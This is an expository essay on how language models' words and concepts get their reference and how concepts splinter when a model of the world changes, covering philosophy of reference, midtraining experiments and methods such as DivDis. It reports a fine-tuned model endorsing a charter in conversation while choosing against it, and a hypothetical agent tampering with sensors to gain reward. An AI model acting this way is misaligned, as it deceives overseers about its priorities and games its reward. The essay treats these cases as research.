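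They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, such as a request to be let out, most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human mind.

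### The intention to borrow

Kripke holds that speakers can borrow a word's reference only if they intend to keep that reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions and so cannot borrow reference. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They think the intention can be implicit, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

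Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the intention can be implicit, but they think it still requires the right concepts. If someone who had learned about Peano later named a pet aardvark "Peano", the speaker would have two concepts for the same name, and the active one would determine which was meant. Likewise, a speaker who says "A bat is stuck in the window" has either the animal or the sports equipment in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing that could determine the meaning in this way, because it stores a single vector, or list of numbers, for "bat" in both senses.

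That is true only of the first step in processing a sentence. Later layers combine each word with the words around it, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes such models as learning representations that depend on context. A model can therefore be in one state when "bat" follows a sentence about caves and in another when it follows one about cricket. This answers the argument from the single vector, but it does not show that either state is an intention.

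Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. But someone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument should expect this, as with the teams that marked cows and pasture. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the two models would refer to different things because their training texts had different histories, so the example counts only against the view that a model's meanings come from something inside it.

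### Copies and new names

A photocopier has no intentions, but a copy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this derivative meaning. A text has derivative meaning if it gets its meaning from an earlier text whose writer had beliefs and intentions. They ask whether all of a language model's output could have derivative meaning, even though models write sentences that nobody has written before.

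A program that picks single words at random from its training text copies each word, so each word keeps its reference. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order by accident. A language model's word order depends on its training text. The model produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and it would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think this dependence is enough for new sentences to inherit their meaning.

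New names are harder to explain as copied from human speakers. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so GPT-4 had no earlier use to copy.

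*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output has meaning because the designers meant the model to produce true and relevant sentences. Similarly, a bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer, though nobody at the bank had him in mind. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's output had meaning.

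They also consider the people who rate a model's answers, write its prompts or read its output. They see readers as the most promising source, but a reader can understand a sentence written in sand by the wind just as well. The simplest explanation may be that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On that view, this would be evidence that models have intentions.

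Even if they do, the qua problem returns when a model coins a word for a kind. The facts about Marion Starlight fit only one man, but a group of examples can belong to several kinds. Suppose a model reads medical records, groups some patients together and calls their condition "torvic". The patients may share a disease, a wider family of diseases and a hospital. If the model defines "torvic" in ordinary medical terms, it can borrow the kind from those terms. If it has only the records, it faces the same problem as Adam in the forest.

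### What training selects

Borrowing concerns words, but a model also has internal states that help produce those words. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that these states can be about the world if they meet two conditions from teleosemantics. They must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and training must have selected them because they carry that information.

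Text can carry information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. To explain how a model's internal states are selected for carrying this information, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further to give accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how things are, so this training keeps states that carry the right information. They think predicting text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because these help it predict the next move. On this account, a model doesn't need cameras or a robot body, and having them isn't enough, since a model that receives pixels may still represent only patterns of pixels.

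In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (a 2026 reply in a journal issue dated 2023), Cojocariu argues that the problem remains unsolved. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so the world selects the frog's states directly. A language model's states are kept if people approve of its text, so the model is in contact with the world only through its raters.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon adapt their use of "outside" to a place where going out without a suit is lethal, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Its states depend on text about a world, and they change only when someone trains it on new text.

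The example is good, but it may not count against reference. Someone who has only read about Mars might give the same bad advice and still be talking about the outside. In text from Earth, being outdoors nearly always goes with having air to breathe, but on Mars a person can be outdoors without breathable air, just as a cow on a beach can be away from grass. The model made a bad prediction about a new case, but it could still have borrowed the word. Cojocariu's point about the raters is more serious for an account of internal states, because that account was supposed to give the states content that does not depend on human interpreters.

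Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because training rewards whatever helps with prediction. If so, a model's word "elm" could apply to elms while the internal state associated with it covers some other class.

### Outputs with nothing to borrow

Suppose engineers add a classifier head, a final layer that outputs 1 or 0, to a language model. They train it on reviews, with 1 for favourable reviews of films and 0 for unfavourable reviews of restaurants. Unlike the word "favourable", the head's output 1 has no history of use in English. Calling it "favourable" makes no difference to any update if the label enters the loss only as a number. The head could learn to output 1 for favourable reviews or for film reviews, since both rules fit the training examples.

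The hundred copies of BERT were in this position. Whatever they had learned about words from English text did not determine which rule the new layer would follow.

In-context learning is different, because the labels are part of the model's input text. The user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and adds a new case for the model to label, without changing any parameters. The ordinary use of a label such as "favourable" can then affect how the model labels the new case.

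In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested them on cases where the features conflicted. With the labels 0 and 1, both versions strongly preferred to classify reviews by whether they were favourable rather than by features such as length. On pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions more often used whether one sentence implied the other.

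The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the feature they would otherwise neglect, using meaningful label words, an instruction, or a short explanation after each example. For comparison, they replaced half the examples with ones that separated the two features. The table gives results for the instruction-trained version on pairs of sentences. Each figure is the percentage of conflicting cases that the model sorted by the intended feature instead of by whether one sentence entailed the other.

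| Prompt | Government text or fiction | Length | Negation | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 0 and 1 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| Meaningful label words | 95.5 | 22.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| Instruction | 70.7 | 34.1 | 63.4 | 35.4 |
| Explanations | 76.4 | 53.8 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Half the examples separate the features | 66.0 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 51.9 |

For the type of text, label words had a larger effect than examples that ruled out the other feature. Across all tasks, label words raised the average share from 30.5 to 54.9 per cent. Instructions raised it to 54.7 per cent, but they lowered the original GPT-3's average by 2.4 points.

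When the labels were "short" and "long", the model followed length in only 22.8 per cent of the conflicting cases, less often than when the labels were 0 and 1. If the model borrowed these words from English, they still referred to length in its answers, so most of its labels in those cases were false. Borrowing would explain why those labels count as mistakes, but it did not make the model follow length.

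These models are now very old, but newer ones still show a difference between ambiguous and informative examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on prompts with two, four or eight examples. The models were more accurate when the examples identified the task than when the examples were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

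### Documents before examples

Developers can also try to settle an ambiguity before fine-tuning through midtraining, in which they train a model on documents that explain what the later examples are meant to teach. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models on different sets of documents explaining the same preferences about cheese. One set attributed them to a concern for affordability, and the other to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of the preferences, and each model generalised towards the value in its own documents.

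Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how robust this effect is in models that chose a ship for a trading run. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

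The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that went against the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues regard this as a sign that midtraining is brittle. But both rules had fitted the original examples, and the documents had helped the model choose between them. After the change, every example in the charter model's training set still fitted profit, while 164 contradicted the charter, so a learner that picks rules without exceptions should have switched to profit.

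The charter model's statements about the charter hardly changed. In ordinary conversation, it described and endorsed the rules about as often as the model that still followed them. A user who asked about its priorities could not have told from its answers how it would choose.

The documents also had less effect on clauses that the examples did not cover. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples involved only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the other two made one model more likely to follow them, but far from reliably. It followed them 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model without that training.

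Other stages of training can change what a model learns from the same examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from different points in its initial training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became measurably more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about misbehaving AI systems tended to disappear after a model learned to reason through problems.

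Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its choices. For models that answered without writing out their reasoning, the charter documents had much less effect than they had with examples. Models that wrote out their reasoning often used the charter to narrow down the ships, sometimes quoting phrases that occurred only in the documents, but then still chose the profitable ship.

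## What happens to a concept when the model of the world changes

The researchers who trained models to choose ships knew that profit and the charter could conflict, so they could write 164 examples in which they did. They could not have written such examples for a distinction that nobody had drawn yet. The jade collector of 1850 was in this position, as is any learner whose model of the world does not distinguish two kinds. When that model of the world becomes more detailed, a concept that seemed to have one extension may turn out to have several possible ones.

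The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. For example, the ideal gas law describes a sample by its pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and treats all gases alike. A finer model also distinguishes nitrogen from oxygen. In that model, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" could be a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, so one coarse description corresponds to many finer ones.

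The van der Waals equation, which treats each gas differently, is more accurate than the ideal gas law, but the extra detail matters only in some conditions. For one mole of nitrogen or carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 300 kelvin, both equations give a pressure within 1 per cent of 1 bar. In a single litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 24.9 bar for every gas, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. A chemist who had worked only with low-density gases would have had no reason to ask which gas a rule about "gas" applied to.

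### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, defines a model as a combination of three things:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as temperature or colour. E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others. In the ideal gas model, Q gives the pressure once the other three features are known.

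This definition is loose enough to cover both physics and everyday morality. Armstrong wanted it to describe the step from one imperfect model to the next, which he thinks theories of ideal learners leave out. A learner using Solomonoff induction would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting weight from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. The calculation would not show that this shift, unlike the others, had left some old concepts without a clear counterpart.

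Let M* = {F*, E*, Q*} be the finer model. A map q sends each fine environment that the old model covered to its coarse description, so the litre of nitrogen and the litre of oxygen both go to "a litre of gas". M* is a refinement of M if every coarse environment corresponds to at least one fine one and M* does at least as well as M by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong thinks most changes of model happen in two steps, first a refinement that splits the old descriptions and then an improvement in the probabilities.

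His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about a factory that sorts "bleggs" from "rubes". Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark, and rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't. Suppose a sorting machine's model records only colour and texture, and its reward function R counts the red objects. A finer model adds shape and glow. Armstrong calls a new reward function R* a refactoring of R if

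R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every fine environment e* that the old model covered. In other words, R* must give the same reward as R wherever R applied. Counting red objects passes this test, but so does counting smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow, because a rube has all four properties and a blegg has none. Any weighted sum of the four counts also passes if the weights add up to 1.

Then a furry red cube appears that does not glow. It adds 1 to the count of red objects, 0 to the count of smooth ones, and 0.75 to a sum that weights the four properties equally. The finer model has splintered the reward, because several natural ways to redefine it fit the old cases but disagree about a new one.

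Without the word "natural" in the definition, a reward that counted every red object except one particular rube would also be a refactoring, and any new object would splinter any concept. Armstrong takes a natural refactoring to be roughly one that is simple to state in terms of the features, and he accepts that this makes splintering a matter of degree. This criterion also brings back Goodman's objection, since what is simple to state depends on the features one starts with. The formalism can therefore locate a split only relative to a choice of features, and it provides no justification for that choice. Armstrong himself remarks that it makes a big difference whether a model records the temperature or the departure from a standard temperature.

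Extra features need not cause a split. Suppose the new model distinguishes red from reddish purple, every rube is one or the other, and every blegg is some shade of blue. The machine can then count both reddish shades as rube colours, and sorting by shape or texture still gives the same result as sorting by colour.

### Detecting a split

A machine can look for splintering by constructing the natural refactorings of its reward and checking whether they agree. Armstrong recommends starting from the machine's model of the training environment each time, because a split can go unnoticed over a series of small steps.

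Suppose every red object in training was a cube, and the machine recorded only colour. It then moves to a warehouse where colour and shape are independent, but it still records only colour, so "count the red objects" carries over. When it later starts recording shape too, the instruction carries over again, because its previous model already covers the whole warehouse, where counting cubes would give a different total. The machine finds no ambiguity at either step. But if it compares its final model directly with the training environment, it finds two natural candidates for what to count, red objects and cubes, because the training objects fitted both.

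This comparison can also uncover features that nobody noticed during training. In Yudkowsky's story, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. Suppose the machine learns to test for metals and finds that many rubes outside the training set contain vanadium. If all the training rubes contained palladium, the metal is another property that the labels might have marked. The machine can find out which metal the training rubes contained only if someone kept the training objects or it can infer what they contained.

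Armstrong suggests a similar check on how people interpret a network. Engineers might think that a network recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They can collect photographs with and without this pattern, keep them out of the network's training, and confirm that the pattern matches the network's output. If the pattern and the output later disagree, as they would for the altered panda image that a network labelled "gibbon", the interpretation has splintered, even if the network's features have not changed.

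### New inputs and new features

Armstrong also counts a classifier's trouble with unfamiliar inputs, such as cows on beaches, as splintering. One critic objected that splintering is a change a system makes to its own features, and that meeting an unfamiliar input is a different event. Suppose engineers train a classifier on black cats and white dogs, so that it learns to sort them by colour, and then show it a white cat. The classifier gets the answer wrong, but its features and probabilities are the same as before. Most neural networks never revise their features in the critic's sense, since training changes only their parameters.

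Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, given that ways of handling one problem might help with the other. The critic replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling the environment or having the system detect changes in it, but to guard against dangerous revisions they have to change how the system revises its model. The critic agreed that the remedies may be much the same once things have gone wrong. The critic also warned that no measure of uncertainty will catch every bad situation in advance, and Armstrong answered that he thinks of detection as a matter of degree.

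In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong treats visiting a slightly different place and changing the basic account of what exists as points on a single continuum. His formalism supports this, since adding environments to E while leaving the features F alone is also a change of model. The critic had granted that the line between the two kinds of change can be moved, because anyone can describe a system as having fixed features by putting all its changes into Q.

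Still, the distinction matters for choosing training examples, because the engineers could have photographed a white cat at the start but could not have planned for a split that depends on a feature no one had discovered yet.

### Newton's mass

A well-known split of this sort occurred in physics. Isaac Newton used a single quantity, mass, and held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity and that its mass does not depend on how fast it is moving. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, and it grows with speed. If m₀ is a body's rest mass, v its speed and c the speed of light, its relativistic mass is

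m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²).

| Speed | Relativistic mass divided by rest mass |
|---|---|
| 30 kilometres per second (the Earth in its orbit) | 1.000000005 |
| 0.1c | 1.005 |
| 0.6c | 1.25 |
| 0.9c | 2.29 |

At 0.6c, the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is 1.25, so rest mass times velocity is only 80 per cent of the body's momentum. At the speed of the Earth, the two quantities differ by five parts in a billion, which no measurement in Newton's time could have detected. The difference became measurable around 1901, when Walter Kaufmann measured how far electric and magnetic fields deflected very fast electrons from radium.

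Newton's model splinters in Armstrong's sense when relativity replaces it. The two successors agree only approximately on the old cases, because they differ slightly at any speed above zero. This is why Armstrong's full definition allows an approximate match.

Hartry Field used mass as an example of partial reference. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "mass" in Newtonian physics partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, and did not determinately refer to either. On his account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every reading and false if it is false on every reading. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" was therefore true when Newton's followers said it. "A body's mass is the same at every speed" was neither true nor false, because it is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass. "Momentum is mass times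 velocity" was also neither true nor false, because it is true only of relativistic mass.

However, joining these two sentences with "and" produces a sentence that is false on both readings. Field's account can therefore explain how Newton's theory was mistaken even though neither claim was definitely false by itself. If we instead pick one quantity, we have to say that Newton was right about one claim and wrong about the other, and we need a reason for choosing which.

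### Whether the reference was settled all along

Putnam argued in his Twin Earth thought experiment that calling XYZ "water" would already have been a mistake in 1750. This suggests that "mass" could also have had a determinate reference before Einstein. The main argument for this view is that it makes sense of how we talk about discoveries. Iikawa and Sasaki give the example of Antoine Lavoisier, who thought that oxygen was the source of all acids. He was wrong, but we still count him among the discoverers of oxygen, which suggests that his word "oxygen" referred to the same element as ours.

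Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, also offers some support for determinacy. He accepts that nothing settles which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms, but argues that this imprecision does not normally make their reference indeterminate. If one quantity had satisfied everything Newton believed about mass, it would not have mattered which of those beliefs defined the word. "Mass" looks like an exception, because different quantities satisfy different beliefs of Newton's.

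Mass is also a harder case for Putnam than water. There was no XYZ on Earth in 1750, so the causal link to the samples gives a reason to exclude it. But every object Newton weighed had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass, so the causal link to those objects gives no reason to prefer either. A defender of determinacy could argue that rest mass is the more important property because it is the same for every observer. Putnam thought that the important properties of a substance are normally structural, but he also said that importance depends on our interests. An engineer designing a particle accelerator has good reason to be interested in momentum, which is relativistic mass times velocity.

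#### LaPorte: scientists refine a vague word

LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that scientists found the sentence "whales are mammals, not fish" to have been vague in the language of earlier speakers, and made it true by changing the meanings of its words, rather than discovering that it had been true all along. The facts about whales rule out some decisions, such as counting them as rodents, but leave more than one open. Levy's review, also called *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, gives LaPorte's example of monotremes, the egg-laying animals that include the platypus. Biologists could just as correctly have decided that these were not mammals.

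LaPorte's best evidence is the history of jade. According to LaPorte, Chinese speakers had applied their word for jade only to nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite, whereas Putnam thought they had applied it to both from the beginning. Chinese craftsmen knew nephrite so well that they recognised the new stone as a different mineral. If the word had already referred to whatever shared the samples' inner structure, they should have refused to call the new stone jade, but after a period of debate they extended the word to it.

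Stones with the same structure can also end up with different names. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colours had the same structure. It is hard to see what fact about the stones could have required both decisions.

Levy thinks the jade example needs more detail. People sometimes call koalas "bears" without believing they are bears, and Chinese speakers may have used "jade" for jadeite in a similarly loose way. To rule this out, we would need to know how much the difference between the minerals mattered to these speakers. This is a fair objection to using jade against Putnam, but it does not explain away the examples of topaz and ruby.

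LaPorte also thinks science generally tends to remove vagueness from our words. A second review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, questions this and finds no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs. It notes that experts convinced the public to stop calling whales fish but did not try to change how people use "jade". If there is no consistent policy, even a learner that knew all the chemistry and biology could not work out from them how a community would use its word.

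*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) describes an older version of the idea, from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In 1945 he argued that most of our concepts have "open texture", meaning that there could always be a case that neither the established use of the word nor the facts would decide. He imagined a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because we know how to make a vague word like "tall" precise, by choosing a height, but we don't know in advance what kind of case will raise doubts about "gold".

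This has already happened with the word "mother". People could once safely assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus. When these could be different women, speakers could decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word have several senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts note that "simultaneous" underwent a larger change. Before Einstein, people took any two events to be either simultaneous or not. In relativity, two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, so the old word lacked a variable for the frame. Waismann thought that in many such cases the question of whether a word has changed its meaning is too blurred to have an answer.

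#### Wilson: the first new case decides

In 1982 Mark Wilson imagined a community of "druids" who had drifted to a desert island and never seen an aeroplane. When one flies over, they call it a "bird", but they would have called it a "house" if they had first found it crashed in the forest. Iikawa and Sasaki report that Wilson compared words to thermometers, which work properly only within a certain range. Before the aeroplane arrived, the islanders' word "bird" applied to birds within the range of things they had met, but whether it applied to anything as unusual as an aeroplane was indeterminate.

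Jackman (1999) describes a similar case in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On the island, all birds fly and all flying things are birds, and the islanders call them "aves". They believe that anything that flies is an ave and that all aves are alive. If they first see an aeroplane in the air, they call it an ave because it flies. When it lands and they see that it is a machine, they give up the belief that all aves are alive. If they first see it on the ground, they say it is not an ave because it is not alive. When it takes off, they give up the belief that anything that flies is an ave. In both cases, they think they are using the word as they always have.

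Jackman concludes that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. His example is "Grant's zebra", a name naturalists introduced around 1820 for zebras in Kenya. A few years later, others named a distinct-looking zebra in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". Naturalists discovered only later that the two interbred near the Zambezi river and blended into each other. Jackman thinks that if naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have become the name of the whole species.

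Jackman argues that what someone meant in 1820 can depend on what other people did in 1823. Many people find this absurd, but he replies that the later events do not cause the earlier meaning. A 1995 claim that Bill Clinton would win re-election became true because of what happened in 1996, and nobody thinks the election acted backwards in time. He also argues that anyone who lets past speakers and experts help fix what a word means, as Kripke and Putnam do, has little reason to exclude future ones. But the meaning later speakers settle on must keep enough of the community's established beliefs and uses, and no rival meaning may keep significantly more.

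Mass is an awkward case for this view. Many twentieth-century textbooks, including Richard Feynman's lectures, used "mass" for relativistic mass, whereas most physicists now use it for rest mass. If later use determines what Newton meant, it is unclear which later use counts. Jackman could say that the question stays open until usage settles, but it may never settle.

The table compares what the three verdicts imply about two sentences from before the relevant discoveries.

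| Verdict | "Mass does not vary with speed" | "This is jade", said of jadeite when all known jade was nephrite |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate all along | True if the word meant rest mass, false if it meant relativistic mass | False |
| Indeterminate and later refined | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Settled by later use | True, given how most physicists now use the word | True |

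No single verdict seems right for every word. Putnam's works well for water, where only one of the liquids was present, and Field's is more convincing for mass, where both quantities were present. For "ave", neither the samples nor the islanders' beliefs support one answer over another, and the order of events seems to have made the difference. An AI system that keeps learning from its own classifications could be in the same position as the islanders, because its first decision about a new case would influence the next.

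### When the concept is a goal

A classifier whose concept splits may mislabel something, but the consequences can be worse if an agent is pursuing the concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this value splintering, which occurs when a goal, reward or preference stops being valid because it relied on correlations that held in training but do not hold in the world, or that later break down.

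Franklin and colleagues give the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police robot trained on the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Most definitions now refer to the brain, but if doctors learned to rebuild brains, that concept would run into the same problem. Franklin and colleagues think that only mathematical concepts are immune. They use the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of carrying a concept across such a change.

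Medicine broke the correlation in the case of death, but an agent can also break one itself. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI system rewarded for lowering the concentration of carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. In training, the readings and the concentration fall together. If the system finds a way to interfere with the sensors, it can lower the readings without changing the concentration. Unlike the cow classifier, which had no influence over whether it would see a cow on a beach, this system has a reason to create the case that separates its two candidate goals, lowering the readings and lowering the concentration.

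The critic who distinguished splintering from unfamiliar inputs proposed preventing splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which will keep their place in the system's model however much the rest of it changes. This would stop the reward from splitting inside the system. But as the carbon dioxide example shows, a system can satisfy a reward defined by sensor readings by tampering with the sensors.

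Armstrong prefers that the system represent both the state of the world and the signals from its detectors. If it considers situations in which the two differ and its reward splits into two versions that disagree, it has found the danger before acting. It still needs a reason to choose the world over the signals, because the training data fit both.

A goal can also omit something that never varied in training. Suppose developers train a system to make people happy, using examples of happy and sad humans. Because every example is human, nothing in the reward counts against replacing people with cheerful-looking robots. Armstrong considers adding a term to the reward such as log Q(e), where Q(e) is the probability of the situation e according to the training model. A situation ten times less probable would then score about 2.3 points lower. He expects this term to be too restrictive by itself,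 because time always moves beyond the training period and people who differed from those in the examples would lower the score. Developers would have to specify which features may change freely, which they can do only for features they have thought of.

People's own values can splinter too. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist. This person could have strong political preferences without ever having to rank those loyalties. After Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, they could no longer act on all of them. Honour is an older example. It has covered reputation, chastity, keeping one's word and taking revenge, and people in societies that prized it probably felt that it was one thing. If an ancient Greek had programmed a machine to increase honour, the machine would have had no clear instruction for a world in which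 these no longer went together.

Armstrong therefore distinguishes cases where people have a definite preference but have described it badly from cases where the preference is undefined. The two can look alike to a machine, but more feedback from people will help only in the first. He thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being with no continuous experience or sense of identity could be happy in our sense of the word, and that people will have to choose. Even so, some ways of extending the concept are clearly worse than others, such as one that counts a world full of statues of happy people as a happy world.

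## Generating the rival extensions and asking which was meant

People can choose how to extend a concept only if they know the options, and engineers often don't. A team has no reason to photograph a cow on a beach, for example, unless it has noticed the grass in its existing photographs of cows. Armstrong and others have therefore tried to automate concept extrapolation. The software looks for several rules that fit all the labels but give different answers for new, unlabelled cases. A person then gives the right answer for one of those cases. If nobody is available, the system can choose actions that do reasonably well under all the rules.

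Ordinary training produces a single rule and gives no sign that other rules also fit the examples. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) note that many chest X-rays of people with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier trained on these images may learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs, and then do badly on patients who haven't had treatment yet. Training several copies with different random seeds is an unreliable way to find the other rule, because the copies often all learn the simpler cue.

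### Heads that fit the labels and disagree elsewhere

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), trains the alternatives together. Each image passes through one shared network and then through several small output layers, called heads, each of which gives an answer. Engineers need a set of labelled images and a set of unlabelled images from the setting where they will use the classifier. Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones also include cows in deserts and camels in meadows.

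Training lowers the sum of three terms:

L = Σ (label loss of head i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ (imbalance of head i),

where the engineers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The label loss is the usual one, so every head has to fit the labelled photographs. I(i, j) is the mutual information between heads i and j on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of photographs for which head i answers a and head j answers b, then

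I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The table gives this quantity for three pairs of heads on 100 unlabelled photographs, with 25 of each combination of animal and background.

| Pair of heads | Both answer "cow" | Both answer "camel" | Answers differ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animal classifiers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| An animal classifier and its exact opposite | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 bit |
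| An animal classifier and a background classifier | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 bits |

Simply rewarding disagreement would favour a pair of heads that give opposite answers on every unlabelled photograph over a pair in which one classifies by animal and the other by background. But the opposite heads rely on the same feature, so they have found only one way of dividing the animals. Their penalty is as high as for two identical heads, because anyone who knows one head's answer can work out the other's. The animal and background classifiers receive no penalty, because on these photographs the animal reveals nothing about the background.

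A head that answered "cow" for every unlabelled photograph would also share no information with any other head. The imbalance term therefore penalises a head if its proportion of "cow" answers differs from the proportion the engineers expect.

### Choosing a head

Once the heads differ, the software ranks the unlabelled photographs by how far apart the heads' answers are. People label the top few, and the engineers keep the head that gets the most right. One label for a cow in the desert can be enough. A photograph of a cow on grass would not help, because both heads give the same answer for it.

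Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and water birds. In the labelled set, every bird appeared against its usual background. They measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent. A pair of networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8 per cent. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0, because labels help little when training has not produced a good network to choose.

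They also used the images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, where Shah and colleagues' networks had relied entirely on the digit. When the digit and vehicle always matched in the labelled data, earlier methods classified the vehicles in mixed images no better than chance, while DivDis achieved more than 75 per cent accuracy. A visualisation of the regions that affected each head's answer highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, so someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could pick the right head from a single training image, without seeing a mixed one.

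A more familiar way to decide what to ask is to request labels for the inputs a single model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this can fail when the model has learned a misleading cue. A network that has learned to detect grass may label a cow on a beach "not a cow" with high confidence, so this method would never select that photograph for a person to check. Two heads can give opposite answers with high confidence, and their disagreement brings the photograph to the engineers' attention.

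### Smiling faces marked "SAD"

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on concept extrapolation, released a set of images called HappyFaces to measure how well software generates the alternatives. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the images as photographs of faces with a word written across them. Every smiling face in the labelled set has the word "HAPPY", and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The software has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without any labels for the mixed images.

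The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. Low mix rates are harder because the software has fewer conflicts to learn from. The benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90 per cent accurate, and the average accuracy for mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent.

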